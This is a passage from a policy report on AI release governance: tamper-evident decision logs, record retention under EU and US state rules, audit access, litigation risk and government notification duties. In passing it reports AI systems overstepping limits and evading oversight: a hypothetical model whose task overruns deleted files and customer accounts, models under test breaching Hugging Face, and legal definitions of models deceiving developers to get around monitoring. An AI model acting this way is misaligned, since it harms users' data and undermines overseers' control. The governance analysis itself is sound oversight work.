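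The measurements come from one computer and one simple policy, so other systems will have different numbers. Beshane discloses the prototype's limits, and also that the released code did not reproduce the performance published for an earlier version. The prototype can't detect that somebody has restored the whole log to an older valid state, which is the same problem as deletion, and its operator can drop records that are not yet in a signed tree. Beshane concludes that detecting split views requires outside witnesses.

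A delay of 16 milliseconds per record is a serious problem for a chatbot that answers thousands of requests a second, but trivial for a release gate. At 240 records a second, even the 2.2 million yearly weight-loading events in the earlier example would take only about two and a half hours to write. A developer could also withhold a model from users until enough witnesses have countersigned a tree head that covers the approval, much as Valsorda's service doesn't activate a user's new key until the log entry is published. Waiting for the witnesses would usually add minutes to a process that takes weeks. Witnesses and notification recipients can be offline, so the developer needs a rule for that case, such as a waiver with its own record.

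In an emergency stop, the system should instead stop the model first and then write the record, because losing one record is better than leaving a dangerous model running while a disk recovers.

### From the decision to its effect

A safely stored record of a decision does not show that anyone carried out the decision. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes a format that separates the evidence for each stage. Suppose Heron 2's weekly check finds 52 overruns, above the limit of 40, so the developer has to end computer tasks within 24 hours. AIREP would divide the evidence into four kinds of record.

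| Record | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Osei orders an end to computer tasks | Whether the servers got the order |
| Control | The servers report receiving the instruction | Whether they acted on it |
| Execution | The servers report switching off the feature | Whether it really stopped working |
| Effect | A test account asks for a computer task and gets a refusal | Whether Osei's decision was right |

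Developers can easily blur these stages. "We withdrew the feature on Tuesday" might mean that somebody gave the order that day, or that the last server carried it out that day. Under the AIREP format, a sender's report that it sent an instruction doesn't count as evidence that anyone received it. The format also includes a hash of the authorized action and a hash of the action the server carried out. If the gate approves build 4 and a server loads build 3, the two hashes will differ.

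AIREP grades each record separately. The lowest grade means only that the record is well formed and its hash is correct, which a forger could also achieve. The next grade requires a signature from a key that the reader has accepted independently of the record. The highest requires a recent tree head or similar summary signed by an independent witness. When AIREP software compares the records, it reports missing evidence as missing, not as success or failure, so if one of 12 servers never reports back, the outcome there is shown as unknown.

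The evidence for AIREP so far concerns correctness. All 54 commands in the release test succeeded, and a verifier written by an outsider matched the expected results in 17 of 18 cases. Abak attributes the one disagreement to a mistake in the expected results. Abak didn't measure speed, storage or ease of use, and no outsiders have yet tested a producer and a verifier together on the same version.

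Both RuntimeGuard-AI and AIREP record the decisions of running systems. AIREP's list of possible decisions includes "release" and "block", but these apply to a single output or action, like the filters described earlier, not to a whole model. Neither paper tests a release gate. The methods should transfer fairly easily, since a gate makes far fewer decisions, but a developer would have to add fields for the reasons, dissent and conditions that a release decision involves.

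### Integrity, truth and completeness

A log has integrity if its entries are still what their writers first recorded. It is truthful if the entries match what happened, and complete if every event that should have an entry has one. Chains, signatures, trees and witnesses protect only integrity. Mih and Abak say that their designs can't detect a false record written by someone with a valid key. Mih claims that a witnessed log can prove "completeness", but only in the sense that nobody has removed entries from the part the witnesses have covered, so the proof can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

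These checks would therefore not catch the engineer who relabeled 20 of Heron 2's 29 overruns as successes, because every later hash would be correct. One remedy is for the test server to log a hash of each task's transcript as soon as the task ends, before anyone has scored it. The engineer could still change the scores but not the transcripts, and an independent reviewer could rescore a random sample. If 20 of 2,000 scores are false, a sample of 100 has about a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 about a 96% chance. This doesn't help if the engineer controls the test server, or if the simulated tasks were too easy.

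Cross-checks against deployment systems can find missing approvals. Once an hour, software could compare the hash of every model serving users with the approvals in the log and flag any model without one. To hide such a model, someone would have to alter the deployment system's records as well as the log, and if duties are separated, different people would control the two. A cloud company's own records of what it hosts would be harder still to alter.

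Missing records of blocked models are harder to find, because a blocked model doesn't appear on any server that customers use. Refusing to load unlogged models doesn't make developers log their blocks, since nobody needs an inclusion proof to keep a model off the market. Sequence numbers can help if the log assigns them at submission, before anyone knows the outcome. The log issues a signed receipt with each number and sends a copy to somebody outside the team that submitted the candidate, such as the board's safety committee. If the gate blocks the model and someone later removes the entry, a number will be missing. If they renumber the later entries to close the gap, the log will no longer match the receipt or the witnessed tree heads. If they never record the outcome, the entry will stay open, and an inspector can ask why.

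A candidate that nobody submits gets no number. But testing a large model leaves other traces, such as computing jobs, access to test data and invoices from outside evaluators. An inspector can compare these with the log and ask about any safety test on a build that has no entry. Outside evaluators are especially useful because they know which builds they tested and keep their own records.

The developer might also keep a second log. Mih acknowledges that witnesses can't rule this out, since they see only the log that the developer sends them. The developer can reduce the doubt by naming its official log in its published safety policy, so that an approval recorded anywhere else doesn't count. If it then makes its real decisions in another log, the comparison with deployment systems will turn up models in use that have no approval in the official log. A hidden decision to block a release would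 be harder to discover, because it puts no model into use. If two executives agree by phone to drop a model before any test has begun, there may be no record to compare with the log, and outsiders will learn of the decision only if one of the executives discloses it.

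## How long records are kept, who may inspect them, and the legal risk of keeping them

Protecting a log from alteration does not help an inspector if the developer has already deleted it. Several laws and codes now set minimum periods for keeping AI safety records, but most apply to models that have reached the market, so they may not cover the record of a blocked model. A surviving record is useful only if someone outside the release team may read it, and a developer's lawyers may advise against writing one at all.

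### Retention periods

The longest retention period is in Measure 10.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which has signatories document a model's architecture, its place in larger AI systems, its evaluations and their results, and its safety mitigations, and keep these documents for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The measure covers key decisions only after it sets this period, and it lets developers wait for a request before compiling them, so it is unclear whether the ten years apply to them. On a narrow reading, a developer could keep its test results until 2036 but delete its reasons for accepting them in 2027. Keeping both would be safer, since a developer that has deleted its reasons can't compile them when asked.

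Measure 9.4 requires developers to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the documentation, whichever is later. According to the Code's recitals, developers should start documenting before anything goes wrong, because the information that could explain an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time they notice the problem. Under the Code's separate transparency chapter, signatories keep earlier versions of a model's documentation form for ten years after the model goes on the market, according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

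The AI Act sets a much shorter retention period for the logs of AI systems in use. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* explains that under Article 26(6), organizations that use a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must keep its automatic logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. This applies only to logs under their control. The European Union's July 2026 amendments to the Act left this article unchanged but postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

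Six months would be too short a time to keep a release gate's access records. The entry for the refused attempt to loosen Heron 2's overrun rule is dated April 6, 2026. If the developer deleted it that October, later readers of record 44 would never learn of the attempt.

US state laws mostly require developers to keep material that they leave out of their publications. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), a developer that redacts a safety document before publishing it must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), developers may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public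 safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and must describe and justify the redactions where possible.

New York's law was stricter before the legislature amended it. As first signed, it required developers to keep unredacted safety protocols for as long as they deployed a model and for five years afterward, the National Law Review reported. It also required them to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them.

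Illinois also ties record retention to deployment, but for audit reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year. They must keep the unredacted report while they deploy a model and for five years afterward, and publish a redacted copy within 30 days, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

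| Rule | What the developer or user keeps | Minimum period | If the model stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 10.1 | Model description, evaluations, safety mitigations; perhaps key decisions | 10 years after the model goes on the market | The period never starts |
| EU Code, Measure 9.4 | Serious-incident documentation | 5 years after the incident or the documentation, whichever is later | Relevant only if there is an incident |
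| EU Code, transparency chapter | Earlier versions of the documentation form | 10 years after the model goes on the market | The period never starts |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | 6 months | There is no use to log |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Information redacted from published safety documents | 5 years | Often nothing to redact |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unredacted audit report | Deployment plus 5 years | Protects a block only if the audit report mentions it |

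The last column shows a serious gap. If OpenAI never releases GPT-6.1 Astra, the ten years in Measure 10.1 never begin. A period that runs "after" an event is a weak basis for any duty when the event doesn't happen, though one could argue that a model that never reaches the market stays under the rule forever. Records of blocked builds are probably better protected if the model later reaches the market. In the Code's glossary, "model" can refer to several versions, depending on context, so the approval of Heron 2's build 4 arguably starts the period for the records of the blocked build 3. If the developer had given up after build 3, those records would have had less protection than the records of a released model.

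Developers can close this gap by counting the retention period from the gate outcome instead of the launch. A simple policy would be to keep each decision record for ten years after the latest gate outcome for that model or any retrained version of it, and for at least five years after the last user loses access. The second condition matters for models in use for more than five years, because "deployment plus five years" is then longer than ten years from launch.

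A developer should keep access records that involve the gate's rules, the test results or the log itself for as long as it keeps the record of the decision they could have affected. It can delete routine records of servers loading weights sooner. Access records often name people, and European data protection law doesn't allow companies to keep personal data longer than they need it. A developer can delete the content of an old entry but leave its hash in the log, so that the remaining entries can still be verified. It should log the deletion as a separate entry that cites the rule that allowed it.

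### What inspectors can see, publish and be refused

The closest inspector is the company's internal audit team, which reports directly to the board. In principle, nobody can deny it information. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts the team's possible work into three levels. At the model level, auditors check whether tests and safeguards work. At the system level, they check what surrounds the model, such as access controls and logging. At the governance level, they check who may decide what, including release gates and override controls. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive. They also expect governance findings to stay current longest, because decision rights change less often than models. These ratings are reasoned judgments, since few AI developers have internal audits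 to measure.

If such a team audited only once a year, it could find skipped steps at the gate, but too late to stop the releases involved. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about three releases, some of them many months old. The team could review each decision record within a few weeks and leave the slower questions about authority and independence to the annual audit.

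Internal auditors can't reassure the public much, since they work for the company and their reports go to its board. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors verify developers' safety claims with deep access to non-public information, including governance records and interviews with staff. They define four assurance levels, which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions:

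- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess particular systems.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at the whole organization. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to take still less on trust. At AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

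An audit of release decisions needs at least AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor could confirm that Heron 2 passed its overrun test, but might have to accept the company's word that nobody had overruled the review committee. The tamper-evident logs in the previous section would help with higher levels, because the auditor would have to assume less about old records. Some of the proposal's many authors work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical obstacles well, but their employers could also gain work from the proposal.

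Illinois will be the first state to require an independent annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, published before the governor signed the bill, described the auditor's access to unredacted materials. However, the audit concerns compliance with the law, and a careless release decision can still comply.

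Embedded assessors work inside the company for longer than a normal audit lasts. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced four assessors in November, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

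Bank examiners get their authority from the law, whereas METR gets its access from Anthropic, so comparing the two overstates METR's independence. An embedded assessor who finds something embarrassing to the company has to consider whether it will renew the arrangement. The agreements would be stronger if they specified who may end them, on what grounds, and whether the assessor may tell the public that access has ended.

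The European Union's 2026 amendments give the AI Office inspection powers over AI systems that a developer builds on its own models, with some exceptions. Its officials can enter business premises within the EU, copy records in any form, question staff and seal rooms or files. They can also order a company to keep all the documents they consider necessary for assessing compliance. A company that refuses an inspection ordered by formal decision risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. Officials can't enter premises outside the EU, but they can still demand documents held there, such as logs on a server in California.

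| Inspector | Can see | Can publish | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | In principle everything, including overrides | Nothing publicly; reports to the board | In principle nothing |
| Outside auditor at AAL-2 (proposed) | Non-public technical and governance records; staff | A summary or redacted report | Sensitive details, from the public version |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Unredacted materials on compliance | The company publishes a redacted report | Redacted passages, from the public |
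| METR staff at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee can see | Their own reports | Narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Models, code, data and documents within the agreed scope | Their own findings | Anything outside the scope; confidential details |
| EU AI Office | Records and explanations from staff | Its formal decisions, with the company's name | Very little, though courts can review its decisions |

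The inspector should choose which records to read, because a developer would choose the ones that show its best work. Auditors usually sample at random, but this works poorly for a log with few decisions. If two of Heron 2's 44 decision records had serious faults, an inspector who read ten at random would have only about a 41% chance of seeing at least one of them. It makes more sense to read all 44, which might take a few days, and to sample the access records, since there could be millions of them.

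### Vague rules make records hard to audit

An inspector also needs a rule to compare each record with, and developers' published safety policies often don't provide one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. For each company and criterion, the researchers published a score, the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

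Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard isn't the only reason the scores were low. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

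The study measures what companies promised in writing, not what they did, so a company may be more or less careful about releases than its policy suggests. The scores also involve judgment, although the published reasoning lets critics dispute any of them. OpenAI has since been rewriting its policy.

Stelling and colleagues' most important finding for release records is that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say.

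Heron 2's overrun rule blocks a build if the upper end of the interval reaches 1.0%. The upper end in record 41 is 2.19%, so an auditor can tell that approving build 3 without a waiver would have broken the rule. If the rule had instead been that the company "may consider delaying a release if overruns are severe", either blocking or approving build 3 would have complied. The auditor would have to report compliance whatever the record contained, even if every hash in the log were correct.

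Fines may encourage this kind of wording. SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework binding and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). To limit that risk, a lawyer can replace a number with "as appropriate", because a promise to consider something is hard to break. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments before the California fines took effect, so the fines can't be the whole explanation.

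A good decision record can partly make up for a vague policy. If the policy requires "sufficient" safeguards, the decider can write down how they interpreted that for this release, such as an upper end below 1.0%. At the next release, an auditor can ask whether the decider applied the same standard and, if not, why it changed. Over time, these interpretations become a kind of case law. They could also help a regulator decide what counts as a violation, which Stelling and colleagues say remains legally unclear.

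### The argument that detailed records do harm

Some lawyers would object to giving a decision record so much detail. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Opponents can obtain candid internal notes through lawsuits and investigations.
2. Staff who know this will write less, or write less honestly.
3. People who rely on thin or guarded notes make worse decisions.
4. Detailed records therefore make release decisions worse.

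A company that keeps records of its release decisions risks having to disclose them. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI while investigating possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Such a request could easily cover release decision records, which would be easier for investigators to use than thousands of scattered emails.

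In the US, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts (*Upjohn Co. v. United States*, 1981). Sending a gate record to a lawyer therefore doesn't make the test results privileged. Showing a privileged document to an outsider, such as an embedded assessor, can end the privilege, so a developer can't expect to keep a log for outsiders to check and also withhold it from courts as legal advice. It can keep the advice in a separate file and note in the decision record only that the decider received legal advice.

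But a company that writes nothing down can still have its decisions disclosed by executives or staff, who would then have to rely on memory. Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Testimony in the Musk v. Altman trial has already revealed that the safety committee of OpenAI's board twice requested delays. Staff can also come forward on their own. According to Kodama and Chen, California protects employees who report to the authorities when they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken SB 53, which includes violating its own safety policy.

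The claim that staff will write less is plausible, but it lacks direct evidence from AI developers. People who expect their writing to be used in court may well talk by phone instead. But the effect need not be the same for everyone. A written objection protects a reviewer who opposes a release, because it shows that they gave a warning, and it puts whoever overrules them at risk. Detailed records might therefore lead to more written dissent and fewer overrides, or to more pressure on reviewers to withdraw their objections before anyone records them.

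How the record is written also affects how much staff will hold back. It doesn't have to include every draft, chat message or speculation from the review. Record 41's finding that six of 31 overruns deleted files is more useful to the next reviewer than "this build is a disaster", and less quotable in court. People can still argue freely in a meeting, as long as the record afterwards includes the objections and the decider's answers.

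The third premise is probably true, but it fits poorly with the conclusion. If candid notes improve decisions, a company that stops keeping notes loses all of that benefit, not just the part lost when cautious staff leave things out. The argument works only if guarded notes are worse than none, which can happen, for instance, when a bland record leads a later reviewer to believe that nobody saw a problem. That risk is a good reason to record how many people the company asked for objections, but not to stop keeping records.

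European law also sets a minimum for what a developer must write down. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must justify each release. Once a model is on the market, they must also assess their own framework at least every 12 months and list any instances in which they didn't follow it, with reasons. That list would be useful to an opposing lawyer, but the signatories have already accepted this legal exposure, at least for systemic risks.

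### Deleting records, and having none

A company might instead write detailed records and delete them quickly, but deletion becomes legally risky once somebody threatens to sue or investigate. US companies generally have to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a company permanently loses electronic records because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve them, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the court can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavorable to the company, or decide the case against it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

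Anthropic and OpenAI therefore can't let a normal deletion schedule remove documents that the FTC has asked for. Any developer's system needs a way to impose a legal hold, which suspends deletion of the affected records until a lawyer lifts it. The log should show who imposed the hold, what it covers and when it ended. A company that sets its retention periods in advance and applies them to every model will find it easier to explain a missing record than one that deleted only the file on a model that is now the subject of a lawsuit.

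A missing record can hurt a developer even if nobody destroyed it. US federal evidence rules let a company rely on records it made at the time as part of its regular practice, but they also let an opponent use a gap in those records as evidence that something didn't happen. If a developer normally records its safety reviews but has no entry for one release, a plaintiff can argue that there was no review. Under the EU amendments, the AI Office generally has five years from an infringement to fine a developer over the AI systems the Office supervises. A developer that deletes the record of its reasons after two years could be unable to show them during the remaining three.

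If Heron 2 deleted a customer's accounts on June 20, 2026, and the customer sued, Record 44 would both help and hurt the developer. It would help by showing that build 4 passed a test fixed in advance, that reviewers discussed a stricter one, and that staff were checking 5,000 real tasks a week. But it would also show that the review committee wanted the approval to lapse after 60 days, on June 6, and that R. Osei chose 90. The customer's lawyer would start with that choice. Without the record, the developer might not have to explain it, unless a committee member remembered the advice or had an email about it.

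A detailed record can therefore make the company worse off when somebody ignored good advice, but that doesn't show that the record makes releases less safe. Expecting to explain the extra 30 days under oath gives Osei a reason to think harder about them. The danger is that a decider becomes so cautious that they follow every recommendation, including bad ones, because agreeing with a committee is legally safer than overruling it.

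Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk without hiding the decisions. The EU amendments already allow the AI Office to use information it collects with its new powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. Brundage and colleagues suggest narrow legal protection for good-faith auditing and safety research, as long as it doesn't leave injured people without a remedy. A 2005 US federal law offers a model. Under it, the error analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organizations are privileged, but the patient's original medical record is not. A similar rule for AI would leave records 41 and 44 available to the courts, while protecting a later study of why the reviewers missed a problem.

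## Which outsiders must be told of a release decision, and when

An inspector can only ask about decisions they know exist. Notifications fill that gap.

A release, a dangerous capability found in testing, or a harmful incident can trigger a duty to notify. European and US state rules set deadlines for reporting releases and incidents, but governments learn about dangerous capabilities mostly through voluntary arrangements. None of these rules requires a developer to report that it blocked a release, though complying with several of them could reveal this indirectly.

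Of the three state laws, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The deadlines below come from the EU Code and from the texts of the state laws, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and by the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly.

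| Notice | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Model Report | The model goes on the EU market | AI Office | By that time, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Risks, test results, safeguards, reasons for proceeding |
| EU Code, updated report | The old justification no longer holds, or six months pass | AI Office | 5 business days after the company approves the update | What changed and why |
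| EU Code, incident report | A serious incident involving the model | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Harm, chain of events, the model's role, response |
| All three states, transparency report | Outsiders get a new or substantially modified model | The public | Before or at release | Uses and restrictions; large developers add risk summaries |
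| All three states, internal use | A regular schedule | State agency | Every three months, unless another schedule applies | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk |
| SB 53, incident report | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Date, short description, why it qualifies |
| RAISE Act and SB 315, incident report | A critical safety incident | New York's new AI office; Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Much the same |
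| All three states, urgent incident | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours | The incident |

### Notices of a release

Signatories of the EU Code must give the fullest notice. Measure 7.7 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets them redact the Model Report they give the AI Office only where national security law requires it. If the Code had applied to Heron 2 and the developer had launched build 4 on April 7, 2026, the day of the approval, it could have sent the full report as late as April 28 with the AI Office's agreement. It would still have had to send an interim version without delay, giving the reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape.

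The AI Office therefore learns of an approval but isn't guaranteed time to question it before launch, because a developer can send the report on the morning of the release and doesn't have to wait for a reply. Two notices come earlier, but neither contains a gate outcome. Article 52(1) of the AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model reaches the threshold for systemic risk, or once they know that it will. Whether a model reaches the threshold usually depends on how much computing power they use to train it. Under the Code, developers must also settle their safety framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and show it to the AI Office within five business days. The framework explains how a company makes release decisions in general.

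The five-day limit for updates starts only when the developer approves the updated report. Before that, the developer has to write it within "a reasonable amount of time." The deadline is stricter if the developer deliberately changes a model, because it must finish any update the change requires before the new version reaches the market. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, a model's capabilities and behavior haven't changed or a more capable model will replace it within a month.

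These deadlines apply only to signatories. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among them. Meta declined to sign. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that companies that don't sign compare their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may get more requests for information.

The state transparency reports go to the public and contain much less. Every frontier model developer must publish basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's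 control. A system card can serve as the report. Unlike the Code, these laws don't require the developer to explain how it reached its decision.

Under all three laws, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. OpenAI could therefore let Gray Swan attack GPT-6 Astra in tests without publishing a transparency report. The release to the Daybreak Access organizations probably required one if they used the model for their own work, even though the public could not use it yet.

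The Illinois statute delays the published safety framework and the annual audit until 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says more broadly that many substantive duties begin that year. But the statute sets no later date for its provisions on transparency reports, internal use and incidents, so they should apply from January 1, 2027. That year, large developers will have to summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require, though most will have one because California requires it.

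New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must register by January 1, through a portal that The Paypers (2026) describes. Illinois similarly requires a disclosure statement. The statements in both states cover the company, its owners and its contacts, but neither has to mention a release decision.

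### Notices of an incident

The state definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm: death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. Kodama and Chen's summary table omits the greater-risk condition, so a reader who relied on the table would expect more reports than the law requires.

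The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by two OpenAI models under test shows how much the definitions matter. The Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, throughout a model's life. On its face, it would have required OpenAI to report the breach within five days of learning that its models were involved. Under California's definition, with no reported deaths or injuries, the duty to report would depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI and whether their behavior showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it did not have to report the breach to the state.

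The reporting deadlines also run from different moments. California's runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer can't gain time by postponing a formal conclusion. New York's law mentions both the developer's own determination and reasonable belief but doesn't specify which one counts if they fall on different days, so it would be safest to count from the earlier.

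Most of this information stays within government. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will instead publish anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, concludes that California will need to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

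### Models in internal use

A developer's own staff may use a model for weeks before outsiders hear of it. Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) report by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. The report proposes one format for reporting internal risks that would satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code.

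Under one proposal, a developer would write a new risk report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In the report, the developer would argue that this use is safe and give indicators for each kind of threat. It would share indicators of insider threats mainly with regulators, in confidence, because publishing them could help an insider.

The state laws instead require summaries on a schedule. If a developer sends them every 13 weeks and uses a model internally for six weeks before announcing it, starting at a random point in the cycle, there is only about a 46% chance that a reporting date falls within those six weeks. The state would usually learn of the model from the public announcement. Even when a reporting date comes before the announcement, the developer only has to summarize assessments it has made. California also lets developers choose another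 reasonable schedule on their own, while New York and Illinois must agree to it.

A report triggered by the staff gate would arrive sooner, and the developer could base it on the decision record for that gate. But the developer would have to decide what counts as "substantially more capable". A developer that tests dozens of versions a month might report too many of them, or interpret the phrase so narrowly that it reports none.

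### Dangerous capabilities found in testing

Neither the Code nor the state laws set a deadline that starts when a test reveals a dangerous capability. The Code requires a developer to estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The AI Office receives this estimate, but the Code sets no separate deadline for reporting that a model has exceeded that level.

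The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, created a voluntary arrangement for the US government to see frontier AI models before release. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies had to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose trusted partners who get the model early. The order explicitly does not create a licensing requirement.

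Descriptions of the order differ on when the 30 days end. Taft writes that the government gets access before the model is released to trusted partners, while the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) puts government access before the broader release. For a model released in stages, such as Gemini 4 Argon, those two releases could be almost two weeks apart. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government access for two days would be within the order's terms.

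The White House had finalized the framework by early August but kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore don't know what standards a model has to meet. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish test results or disclose which companies took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say so. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has urged the White House to publish the framework.

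PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) points out that the arrangement resembles a mandatory requirement in Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. But the 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report safety test results on an ongoing basis, whether or not they released a model. The government could therefore have received failed test results for a model that never launched.

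### Which government sees a model first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which cited Politico. Neither company had confirmed this when the article was published. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on September 22. A US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

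Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access beforehand. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the US had access to that model when it was released. But he said his staff had tested another American model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release.

If US officials used their full 30 days to test a model and the British then took the 20 business days that the Code treats as enough for most outside evaluations, the developer would have to finish the model about two months before launch. A company in a hurry might give the second government only a few days or no time at all. The British institute relies on arrangements with the companies, so a request from the US government can be enough to delay its access.

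### What the companies have promised

Some companies have promised to alert governments to dangerous capabilities. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found such promises from Anthropic and Google DeepMind but none from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

Anthropic's promise was the firmer of the two. The company said it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than its ASL-2 Standard, a baseline set of safeguards. Because the promise depended on the protections a model needed, it would have applied even if Anthropic then decided not to release the model.

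Google DeepMind said only that it would "aim to share relevant information" with appropriate authorities if a model reached one of its critical capability levels and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Blocking the model's release might count as mitigating the risk, in which case Google could keep its word without telling the authorities.

It is unconfirmed whether either promise still stands at the end of 2026. Companies can rewrite their safety policies, so anyone relying on these promises should check the current versions. SB 53 makes published frameworks binding, but a large developer can still change its framework if it publishes any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days.

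Developers may also warn one another. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The Future of Life Institute found the details of how they use it unclear.

### Whether any rule covers a block

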